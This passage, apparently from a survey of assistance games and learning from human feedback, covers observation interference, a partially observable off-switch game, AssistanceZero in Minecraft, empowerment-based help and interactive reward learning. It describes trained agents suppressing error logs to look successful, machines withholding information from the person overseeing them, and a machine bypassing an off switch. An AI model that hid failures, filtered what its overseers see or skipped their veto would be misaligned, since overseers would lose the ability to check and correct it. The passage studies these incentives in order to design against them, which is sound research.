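Here *c* is a constant, and *G′* must be a total that some reward function could produce. *G′* can be higher for one sequence than for another as long as the differences cancel out under her beliefs, and no amount of feedback will reveal these differences. Unlike potential shaping, *G′* can change which policy is best. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some reward functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF.

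In other cases the system can resolve the ambiguity. Another agent can install Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work, and the log reports the NumPy installation only if it fails. If the log doesn't mention NumPy, the agent may have installed it successfully or stopped before trying. The system can infer the value of stopping from the monitor's judgements of other, unambiguous logs, and then use her judgement of this log to work out the value of a successful installation.

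Lang and colleagues tested the repair with a simulated person in four versions of these two tasks. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four, while the version given her beliefs found it in three. It failed in the CUDA task with a 50% chance of success, where the agent still suppressed errors. The theory also predicted ambiguity in the CUDA task with a 10% chance, and the researchers attributed the success there to luck. They also proved that if no ambiguity remains, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward. But the tests used the simulated person's exact beliefs, which the researchers had written themselves.

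### Why a helpful machine may withhold information

The agent in the CUDA example hides its failures because training rewards it for how things look to the person. In an assistance game, the machine's reward depends on what actually happens. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, extend the 2016 cooperative game to players who each see only part of the world, and find that the machine sometimes still has a reason to hide things.

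In the first case, the machine does reveal its errors. It is installing CUDA on a remote computer where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, she does best not to run it, and gets 0. If the machine turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The machine's best policy is therefore to turn logging on.

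Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes* with the monitor's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give her a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if she could reproduce the second from the first by discarding details or adding noise, but not the first from the second. They find three reasons for a helpful machine to interfere.

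**The machine has information that it can't give her directly.** Suppose she asks for a list of the versions of a program she can install. Ten are available, but only three work with her other software. The machine can identify those three, but it can convey this only by removing versions from the list. If it lists all ten, she has a 30% chance of picking one that works. If it lists only those three, any version she picks will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, every optimal pair of policies requires the machine to interfere in this way.

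This appears to contradict the theorem behind the off-switch game, that free information never hurts a decision-maker, only if we consider a single action instead of the machine's whole policy. Someone who knows that the machine removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that if interference is defined in terms of policies, there is always an optimal pair of policies without it. The machine doesn't even need to remove anything if it can send her messages or has no private information. They caution that real messages take time to read and that she may not understand them.

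**The machine needs to learn what she wants.** Suppose she is choosing between two computers. She cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, and only slightly about the brand of processor. Today both computers are built for ordinary processors, so her choice will reveal only which brand she prefers. If the machine makes one look like a graphics computer, her choice will reveal which type she prefers, and the machine can use that when it later has to choose for her.

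This reason disappears if she can tell the machine what she prefers. Messages from the machine to her would not remove it. A perfectly cooperative person could also reveal her preference by picking the first computer to mean "graphics" and the second to mean "ordinary". But as with the paperclips and staples, she and the machine would have to agree on this code beforehand, and she would have to ignore which of today's computers she would rather use. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They also note that asking her before every decision would be cumbersome.

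**She makes mistakes.** Suppose she has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual tells her which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better. She is noisily rational with a β of 1. If she reads the manual, she picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the better one is worth 1, and almost never when it is worth 7. Her average reward is

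$$\tfrac12 \times 0.731 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.999 \times 7 \approx 3.86.$$

If she reads the summary, the better setting is always worth 4 as far as she knows. She picks it 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93. The summary makes her slightly more careless about the important choices and much more careful about the unimportant ones. Neither player has any private information here, so a message would convey nothing new. A perfectly rational person would do as well with the manual as with the summary, and the machine would have no reason to withhold the manual.

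Emmons and colleagues measured how these reasons trade off in a simulation with five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers, and the person could see only one of them. The machine could see the other number for some of the products, and could hide products before she chose. When the machine saw two of the numbers she couldn't see and she chose almost at random, it did best to hide four products, which made the choice for her. As she became more rational, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. A machine that saw more of the numbers had reason to hide more products. The simulated person inferred nothing from a missing product, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

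Good and bad reasons for interference can look alike to a monitor. If a machine leaves some versions off a list, she can't tell from the list whether they were incompatible or would have exposed a mistake. If she knows the machine's policy, her beliefs remain accurate on average even when it interferes, which is why Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". But a false label on a computer misleads her if she takes it at face value, even if the machine is acting for her benefit. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers could make systems disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

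### An off switch when neither side sees everything

In the original off-switch game, the person sees the whole situation, and an unsure machine does best to wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives each player a private observation. The person is perfectly rational, and both players still receive the same payoff.

In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has some code for the job, written for either the old or the new version, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

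| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the machine always waits for her permission. With version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. With version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she allows it. The average payoff is 1. But she stops the old code even on the old system, where it would have worked, because she can't tell it apart from the new code, which would have crashed her computer.

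The machine does better to run old code at once and wait only if the code is new:

$$\frac{3 + (-1) + 0 + 5}{4} = 1.75.$$

This is the best that the machine and the monitor can do. The machine bypasses the off switch half the time, even though both want the same thing and the monitor never makes a mistake given what she knows.

The problem would disappear if the machine could tell her which code it had. She would then allow only the combinations worth 3 and 5, for an average of 2, and the machine could always wait. More generally, the machine can always defer to a person who sees everything it sees. It never needs to defer if it sees everything the person sees.

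Between these extremes, more information for the person does not reliably bring more deference. In a second example there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code, all equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| She has version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| She has version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine does best to wait with both types of code. She then allows the code on 2.0 and stops it otherwise, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, the machine does best to run type A at once and wait only with type B, which raises the average to 4/3.

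Waiting is less attractive when the person is better informed, because she now allows code on version 1.1, where type B is worth 3. If the machine also waited with type A, she would allow that there too, at a loss of 2. Running type A without permission is therefore no worse than waiting on version 1.1, and it gains 1 on version 1.0, where she would have stopped it. If she could also see the type of code, the machine could go back to always waiting, and the average payoff would rise to 5/3. So as she learns more, the payoff keeps rising, but the machine defers less at first and then more again.

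Surprisingly, in some games a machine that sees less also defers less. Messages don't reliably help either, unless they can convey everything. In one family of games, a machine that always defers will hardly ever do so once it has one more message to choose from. In another game, the machine defers less often when the person can say less.

If the person and the machine coordinate perfectly, the payoff never falls when either learns more. Coordination includes drawing the right conclusion when the machine waits. In the file example, she should conclude that the code is new. A person who doesn't draw such conclusions can end up worse off with more information, which gives the machine a reason to withhold it from her. Such failures may be common, since experiments on games suggest that people who can't coordinate beforehand often reason only a step or two ahead.

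If the payoffs are right, the person should be glad that the machine bypasses the switch in these examples. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* points out that the payoff both players maximise may not capture all her preferences, in which case the lost veto could matter. Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed over this same question of how far to trust a machine's model of what people want. It is still an open question how common such cases are in practice.

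### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré return to the problem of learning from partly informed judgements. In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes rewarded it for merely moving between the ball and the camera, because they thought it had grasped the ball. With information about what the evaluators believed, the learning system could have attributed their approval to grasping the ball rather than to blocking the view.

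The 2024 paper represented a person's belief as a probability for every possible sequence of states. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic for complex tasks and assume that people think in *features* instead, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. Let λ(*s*) list how strongly each feature is present in what really happened, ε(*o*) how strongly she believes it is present, and *r* how much she values it. Then the real value and her judgement are

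$$G(s) = \sum_i \lambda_i(s)\, r_i, \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_i \varepsilon_i(o)\, r_i.$$

The learning system uses her judgements to solve the second equation for *r*, then puts the result into the first.

Suppose a kitchen robot makes coffee and sometimes spills it, and a person watches on video. She gives 10 to a video in which she believes it made coffee cleanly, and 4 to one in which she believes it also spilled some. The robot can infer that a spill is worth −6 to her, even if what she took for a stain was only a shadow. It can then apply that value to spills she never sees. But if she believes the floor is clean in every video, the robot can't learn from her feedback what a spill is worth. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all the observations vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur. Her beliefs don't have to be true, as long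 as the system knows what they are.

The system needs to know the evaluator's list of features, how they relate to what really happens, and what she infers from each observation, which is everything about her judgement except her values. It can't get all this from her feedback, because an evaluator who approves of the hand in front of the ball may believe that it has grasped the ball, or may not care whether it has. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about biases applies here too, so the model of her beliefs has to come from another source.

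Lang and Forré therefore relax the requirement. A model of her beliefs *covers* the true one if it can represent every combination of values and judgements that the true one allows. It may use different features, as long as a linear translation turns them into hers and preserves what she believes about each observation. If such a model itself leaves no ambiguity, the system can use it in place of the true one.

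They suggest building one from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. They were inspired by research on sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret. If the foundation model represents at least the concepts that evaluators use, nobody would have to list those concepts by hand. This is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper. The tests in the 2024 paper support the basic idea of correcting for a person's beliefs, but not the harder step of finding out what a real evaluator believes.

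## A building assistant in Minecraft

Most of the machines described so far had only a few possible goals, such as coffee or tea, or one of four recipes. An assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows, becomes much harder when there are too many possible goals to list. In 2025 a team at Berkeley tried one with more possible goals than there are atoms in the universe, in which an assistant helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft.

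### Learning and acting in one plan

Rohin Shah and colleagues had argued for assistance games in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In separate reward learning, one part of the system estimates what the person wants (θ) and another acts on the finished estimate. In an assistance game, a single planner does both, and it gathers information about θ only when it expects that to make it more helpful to her.

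In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, but she is at the office and the robot can't ask her anything. She wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, wait until she comes home, ask which filling she wants and finish the pie.

Suppose the right pie is worth 9 to her, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each hour she waits after coming home subtracts 2. The crust takes an hour to make, and so does the rest. A robot that guesses has a pie ready when she arrives, but it is the right one only a third of the time, so it scores 3 on average. A robot that doesn't start until it knows what she wants keeps her waiting two hours and scores 9 − 4 = 5. A robot that makes the crust before she arrives, then asks which pie she wants, keeps her waiting one hour and scores 9 − 2 = 7. A robot split into two parts can't form that plan, because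 the part that acts can't allow for a question the robot will ask later.

Combining the parts also spares her pointless questions. A robot whose only task is to learn θ might ask what colour she would paint her house, or where she would hide if Martians landed, because her answers are part of θ too. A robot that plans ahead can see that it is unlikely to need those answers. It can also learn while she works. If she starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot can fetch the mixing bowl right away instead of first watching her make a whole pie.

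Shah and colleagues also showed that the advantage disappears if all the communication comes before all the action, because the assistance game is then equivalent to separate reward learning. Their argument concerns robots that play the game optimally and, as Shah said on the podcast, does not show how to build one.

### A house that only one player can see

The game in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The person and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game, but the assistant sees only the blocks and what she does with them.

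The reward parameter θ is the whole house. If *d* is the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the present structure into the finished one, both players receive

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

when their actions change the state from *s* to *s′*. Each correct placement or removal therefore earns 1, and each wrong one costs 1.

There are about $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues took the houses from a collection people had built for another study, and set some aside for testing. Because real houses have regular walls and roofs, the assistant can infer much of the rest from a few blocks. Some kinds of help require even less information. Once the person has outlined a foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing what she plans to put on top, much as the robot could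 make the crust before it knew the filling. To help with the final decorations, though, it needs to know exactly what she wants.

### Making a model of the builder

The assistant practises with a simulated person, so the designers first have to decide how that person behaves. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of them the person worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player who couldn't see the blueprint helped. The researchers then compared eight models of the builder, including these four:

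| Model of the builder | Prediction error on people building alone | Built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Planner that maximises reward | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

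The prediction error is the cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people did. By this measure, the noisily rational model, on which much of the theory relies, was the worst of the four. It also built three times as much as real people in the first three minutes. The imitator predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell far behind. The combined model, piKL, searches for high-reward actions but favours those to which the imitator gives a higher probability. Its predictions were almost as good as the imitator's, and it built at about the speed of real people.

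The recordings also showed that imitators predicted people better when they had access to the person's earlier actions. Without that history, the best imitator's error rose from 1.89 to 2.13. The common assumption that a person's action depends only on the present state and her goal therefore made predictions less accurate. One possible reason is that people differ in skill, and a builder's earlier actions give some indication of hers.

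The team trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with the other seven. The assistants trained with the combined models generally helped most, and those trained with the two kinds of reward maximiser helped least. The team therefore trained the final assistant with a combined model based on all 18 recordings.

The simulated person does not change while the assistant trains. In this respect the method is closer to the 2014 hidden-goal model, in which the person's policy was part of the problem, than to the 2016 game, in which the aim was to find the best pair of policies. The assistant adapts to people as they are, including any teaching they happened to do in the recordings, but the method does not include finding ways for them to teach it better.

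### Why ordinary reinforcement learning built nothing

When the person's policy is fixed, the game becomes a planning problem for a single actor that cannot see the whole state. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy according to the rewards it earns. PPO easily learned to build a house it could see, but the basic version learned to do almost nothing when only the person could see the house.

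The payoffs help to explain why. If a block is right with probability *p*, placing it earns

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

on average, which is positive only if *p* is above one half. An untrained assistant's blocks are nearly always wrong, so the clearest lesson it gets from its early attempts is to stop building. The shared reward also rises and falls with the person's own successes and mistakes, which makes it hard for the algorithm to tell whether its actions helped.

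Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks reduced that noise and made PPO slightly more useful. But it also meant that the person and the assistant no longer shared a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could have an incentive to keep the person from building so it can place the blocks itself.

### How AssistanceZero plans

Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a single noisy signal. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates the two tasks during training and combines them in planning. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can calculate what follows from a move because it is given the rules, but an assistant isn't told what the person will do next or whether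 a block will earn 1 or −1.

AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that takes the history *h* of the session so far and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the total reward still to come
- a probability for each type of block at each position in the finished house
- a probability for each action the person might take next

The third output serves as the machine's belief about θ. It doesn't list $10^{400}$ houses, because it treats each position separately.

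Before acting, the assistant runs many short simulations from the present state. At each step, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h, a) + c\, \pi(a \mid h)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a)}.$$

*Q* is the action's average result in the simulations so far, *N* is the number of times they have tried it, π is the network's first output, and *c* sets how much to explore. The second term favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried. The assistant then samples an action for the person from the network's fourth output, works out how the blocks would change, and estimates the reward from its belief about the house. When a simulation reaches a new situation, the network's second output estimates the reward from there on, and the assistant updates the averages along the path. After the search, the assistant favours the actions it tried most often.

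The two players' blocks need slightly different treatment. The person's block is evidence about the house, so the assistant evaluates it with the belief it would hold after seeing it. Its own block tells it nothing new about the house, so it can use its earlier belief. If *h′* is the history after both have acted, and the superscripts mark each player's share of the reward, the estimate is

$$\hat{R} = \sum_\theta R^H(s, a^H; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h') \;+\; \sum_\theta R^R(s, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h).$$

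Suppose the assistant estimates a 40% chance that the person wants a wooden block at the top of a wall. Placing it now would earn −0.2 on average. If the person then adds a wooden block beside that spot and the chance rises to 90%, placing it would earn 0.8 on average. The search can account for this because it updates the assistant's belief after each action it simulates for the person. The assistant can therefore plan to work on the foundation now and return to the wall when it knows more, just as the robot baking the pie planned to ask about the filling.

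During training, the network learns to predict the simulated person's actions, the true house, and the reward that each session goes on to produce. It also learns to choose the actions that the search preferred. The programmers therefore had to know θ in every practice session, although the assistant's choices never depended on it directly. An assistant without memory, which could see only the present blocks, contributed nothing.

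### How much the assistant helped

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two algorithms over 1,000 sessions with houses that the assistants had not seen in training. An earlier model based on imitation played the role of the person.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
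| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% ± 0.9 | 158 ± 3 | 27.0% ± 1.5 |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person did about a fifth less work and still finished more of the house.

Two other assistants used methods like those behind today's coding tools and chatbots. One learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict a builder's next action and acted only when it was confident, like software that completes a programmer's code. The other started from the same network and then learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped people in the recordings. The better model of the builder took 245 actions alone, 240 with the predictor, 241 with the imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero. The imitator built 2.9% of the house and AssistanceZero built 26%.

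This comparison favours AssistanceZero somewhat, since it could practise for as long as the researchers liked, while the imitator learned from only nine recorded sessions of a human assistant. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the imitator, but tuning can't make up for missing examples. They also didn't compare their assistant with one trained by full RLHF, which would have required raters to judge single actions. More than half of these are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

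Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human assistant. The researchers told them nothing about the assistants. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero's at 3.1, and the human's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided).

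Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one session, it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the rest.

The player knows the goal, acts, teaches and corrects, and she does most of this by building. Nobody has to compare videos, as people do in RLHF. When she breaks a block, she repairs the house and informs the assistant at the same time. But she has no off switch and can only undo what the assistant has done, which is good enough for Minecraft blocks but would not be for a real wall.

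Removing the separate judge also left the designers with more work beforehand, because they needed a model of how people build and a collection of finished houses with known goals. A model made from only five people's recordings was good enough to help in the study, which is encouraging because wrong human models had caused problems in smaller games. However, everyone had a blueprint, so they knew exactly which blocks they wanted. The study didn't test people who decide what they want as they build.

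### Does the network reason like an assistant?

Shah thinks assistance games describe well what people should want from a machine, but he doubts that they fit the way developers now build capable systems. The theory describes a machine that tracks a range of possible goals and narrows it by observing people. Deep learning instead searches for a network that scores well in training, and many different networks would behave the same way on the training examples. Some might reason about what the person wants, while others might rely on learned responses that produce the same actions until something unfamiliar happens.

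AssistanceZero partly answers this doubt, because it has a separate output for the belief about θ and a search that uses it. But the trained assistant did just as well without the search, when its first output chose its actions directly, with 80.2% of the house completed and 158 actions by the person. By then the network had already learned from the search. We can't tell from its score whether it still weighs different possible houses or has learned rules such as "continue any wall that she starts". Such rules could have worked well on the test houses too, because they came from the same collection as the training houses.

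The doubt matters more for language models, which have no built-in belief about the user's goal. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers might train one with an assistance game. The messages would be the actions, and the conversation so far would be the state. θ would be a written task description that only the user sees. A second language model, perhaps trained further on real conversations, would play the user. At the end, a third would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

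If a request fits two tasks equally well, an assistant that guesses completes the right one half the time, while one that asks can do so a message later. RLHF usually compares single replies, so a rater may well prefer the confident guess, whereas a reward given at the end of the conversation would favour asking.

The design should also make it less rewarding to mislead the user. In the earlier software log example, a judge who knew what had happened would have marked down hidden failures as well as visible ones. For programming, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a set of tests as the goal and hiding some of them from the simulated user, so that the assistant is rewarded for fixing bugs the user wouldn't notice.

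This plan brings back a separate judge, which the Minecraft game did not need, but only during training. A machine judge may make mistakes that the assistant could learn to exploit. Also, if the language models that simulate users ask for things more clearly than people do, an assistant trained with them may ask too few questions. The paper reports no experiments with the plan.

Other recent work covers parts of the problem. The language model in the Oversight Game learned when to ask for help, but it didn't have to infer anyone's goal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms have a guarantee that AssistanceZero lacks, but the guarantee covers how much reward the players earn, not how a trained network arrives at its actions, so it doesn't settle Shah's question.

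On the podcast, Shah distinguished how developers train a system from what the trained system does. Training on human feedback could in principle produce a machine that behaves like the robot with the pie crust, or one that estimates what people want and then just acts on that estimate.

### Help without guessing the goal

A robot could avoid these inferences by giving the person more control over her surroundings, whatever she wants to do with it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, developed this idea using *empowerment*, a measure of how much someone's actions can affect what happens to her. If $\vec{A}$ is a sequence of her next *T* actions and $S_T$ is the state in which she ends up, her empowerment in state *s* is

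$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A} \mid s)} I(\vec{A};\, S_T \mid s).$$

*I* is the amount of information her actions carry about the final state, and the maximum is over all the ways she could choose those actions. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

In one of the paper's examples, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. If empowerment depends only on which room she ends up in, hers is log₂ 1 = 0 bits when all the doors are shut. Opening B raises it to 1 bit, and opening C as well raises it to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Opening A or D would then add nothing, so the robot opens B and C without asking where she is going.

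Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The robot could move the blocks, but it didn't know which square she wanted to reach. The researchers ran 100 trials for each method and starting position. The table's step counts are averages over successful trials.

| What the robot does | Success from a corner | Steps | Success from the centre | Steps |
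|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases her empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Increases a quick estimate of her empowerment | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

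Goal inference worked best with a short, correct list of goals. When the list was wrong or too long, the robot sometimes moved a block onto the square that the person was trying to reach. She then stood next to the block and waited. Since she no longer moved, the robot learned nothing more about her goal, and neither of them did anything useful for the rest of the trial. A robot that maximised her empowerment avoided this problem, but from the centre she needed about two and a half times as many steps as with a robot that knew the goal.

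The quick estimate in the table measures how widely the final states vary when the simulated person acts at random. Du and colleagues needed it because computing empowerment takes too long for a robot that must respond to people in real time. The estimate is less reliable than the full computation, and occasionally the robot still blocked the goal. But in a study with the Lunar Lander game, an assistant trained with the estimate learned to keep the spacecraft steady, and people landed it successfully more often.

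*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) addresses the problem of scale. Its method learns a compact representation of which future states tend to follow from a person's actions, and uses it to estimate a quantity similar to empowerment. The method did better than earlier ones on artificial test problems and also worked in the cooking game Overcooked.

Empowerment removes the need to know what someone wants, but the robot still needs to know what she can do. In the grid, Du and colleagues told it that she could move to any free neighbouring square. The designer must also choose *T*, how far ahead to count her options. Having more options also doesn't guarantee that she gets what she wants. A robot that acts only to increase her options might clear the counter and leave every tin within reach, but it has no particular reason to make the coffee. In Minecraft, where a builder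 can place and break blocks freely, it might have little reason to finish her roof.

Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. A robot could infer the goal while that works and switch to empowerment when the person gets stuck. With this switch, the robot in the failed trials would have moved the block off her square, and her next step would have shown where she was going.

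## Human-robot teams with and without fixed roles

When a robot moves a block out of someone's way, it changes what she can do, and her next step is evidence about where she wants to go. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, turned this into a way of learning rewards. The machine announces how it will act, the person responds, and the machine uses her response to decide what to announce next. She is still the only one who knows the reward, but the machine now helps produce the evidence it learns from.

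### A machine that sets up the choices

The game runs in episodes. At the start of each one, the machine commits to a policy $\pi^R$ and tells the person what it is. She then picks her own policy, knowing what the machine will do in every state. For her, the machine has become part of the surroundings, and the probability of each next state after her action $a^H$ is

$$T_{\pi^R}(s' \mid s, a^H) = \sum_{a^R} \pi^R(a^R \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R).$$

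Changing the machine's policy changes the person's environment. In the main example, the machine unlocks doors, so each policy amounts to a new maze.

In ordinary IRL, a robot observes a person in one environment, where many of her preferences may never affect her choices. Suppose a woman likes coffee best, then tea, then cocoa. If all three are always available, she makes coffee every morning, and the robot could watch her for years without learning how she ranks the other two. If the robot instead announces that it will keep the coffee cupboard locked on Monday, it learns whether she prefers tea or cocoa from what she makes that day.

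The robot can also find out how much she likes tea. Suppose coffee is worth 1 to her, cocoa 0 and tea 0.7. Each morning the robot offers her a choice between tea and a surprise, which will be coffee with probability *p* and cocoa otherwise. If she chooses perfectly, she takes the surprise only when *p* is above 0.7. She picks tea when *p* is 0.5, the surprise when it is 0.75, and tea when it is 0.625. After these three mornings the robot knows that tea is worth between 0.625 and 0.75, and each further morning can halve the range.

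Kleine Büning and colleagues prove how far this can go. If the person always responds optimally and the machine can create any environment at all, there is a policy to which her response narrows the possible reward functions to

$$\tilde r(s) = \lambda\, r(s) + c, \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

apart from a reward that is the same in every state, which fits anything a perfect chooser does. The remaining ambiguity is harmless because λ and *c* never change which policy is best. The machine can't find the revealing policy without knowing the reward, but it can check any guess about the reward in a single episode.

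The researchers acknowledge that the power to create any environment is a very strong assumption. A household robot can lock a cupboard, but it can't choose where every action leads. The theorem also requires the reward to depend only on the state. If the reward could depend on transitions between states, potential shaping would again be possible, and no commitment could reveal it because its bonuses and penalties cancel in every environment.

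Their less demanding algorithm keeps all the reward functions under which the person's responses so far would have been optimal, picks one at random, and commits to the policy that would be best if that guess were right. If the guess is wrong in a way that matters, her response should rule it out. The machine always acts on its current guess about what would help, so its experiments are a by-product. Its average regret goes to zero if her responses can rule out every guess that leads to bad teamwork and she breaks ties at random.

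If the person is noisily rational, meaning she sometimes makes mistakes, the machine may have no commitment that is best from every starting state, so the usual method of planning backwards no longer gives an exact answer. Kleine Büning and colleagues offer approximate methods, and in their tests a machine that allowed for her mistakes reliably did better than one that didn't.

The main test was a maze of 49 squares in which a simulated person and a machine steer one cart towards three prizes worth 1, 2 and 3. Only the person knows where the prizes are. At each step, the machine unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, and the person tries to move it. When the person responded perfectly and the machine saw the person's whole policy, the machine soon lost much less reward per episode than one that had seen only the person's response to a single random policy.

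That comparison gives the interactive learner more data. A fairer comparison used a noisily rational person with a β of 10 and let the machine see only what happened in each episode. The robot it was compared with also received a new recording every episode, but always from the same environment. These extra recordings helped, but recordings from new environments helped much more. The results were similar in randomly generated problems with 200 states. The figures for the interactive learner include losses from its bad guesses while it was learning.

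The machine can therefore take on some of the teaching work that CIRL leaves to the person. It varies her situation until her ordinary behaviour is informative, so she never has to think about what it will infer. But every partner in these tests was a program that matched the machine's model of human behaviour. A real person would have to understand a complete policy before responding to it, and might object to changes such as a locked coffee cupboard. The study also keeps the roles fixed, since the machine always commits to a policy first and the person always knows the reward.

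### People with a plan and people who adapt

When a machine commits first, the person has to adapt. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) studied how well people adapt and how their flexibility affects a machine that is learning from them.

Twenty people each played two versions of a cooking game based on Overcooked, in which they made and delivered onion soup with a helper agent. In the adaptive version, participants were instructed to respond to whatever the helper did and could choose any available action. In the planned version, the helper followed a fixed plan and participants received their own, with their next action highlighted in red on the screen.

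Bhambri and colleagues report 100% success with the plan. They also report that 50% of participants completed the task without adapting, but this is not the overall success rate for the adaptive version. In that version, ten of the 20 participants took a bowl from their own dispenser instead of adapting to the helper, and all ten finished. Six adapted by taking the bowl from a passing station, and two of them finished. The paper gives no outcome for the remaining four participants, so the success rate was between 60% and 80%.

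The 100% completion rate is also less impressive because anyone who kept pressing the highlighted option would finish. The planned version both removed the need to adapt and told people what to do, so the study can't separate the two effects. The ten people who acted independently had no highlighted plan and did just as well. They could do this because the game doesn't require cooperation, which makes it a poor test of teams whose members need each other.

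People worked faster with a plan. Their active playing time averaged 52 seconds with it and 82 seconds without it (p = 0.03), although some of the times differ between the paper's text and tables. On a five-point scale, frustration over deciding what to do next averaged 2.2 with the plan and 2.75 without. People rated their efficiency in the two versions about equally, averaging 3.95 on a scale where 4 meant no difference. The questionnaire labels the adaptive version Case 1, which may mean everyone played it first. If so, practice may explain some of the gain in speed.

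Simulations then tested how a machine learns in such teams. As in RLHF, it shows the person pairs of clips and asks which she prefers. Here the clips show both players, because her preferences are about what the team does together. In one task, she drives a car and the machine must overtake her on the side she prefers. In another, the two control different joints of a running robot, and neither can make it run alone.

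Learning worked best in a special case that Bhambri and colleagues call *Specified Orchestration*, in which the person has one policy and the machine can see what she would do throughout its training. This makes her a predictable part of the environment, much as in the 2014 hidden-goal model, and leaves the machine with an ordinary single-player problem with an unknown reward. When the simulated person switched among three policies from one episode to the next, the machine had to find behaviour that suited all three, and performance fell, most of all for the running robot.

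Losing access to her policy hurt performance more. The machine then modeled her actions as random, so the clips it made for her to judge showed her doing things she would never do. With no access, it performed much worse on every task tested. When it had access for only the first tenth of its training with the running robot, its performance collapsed once the access ended.

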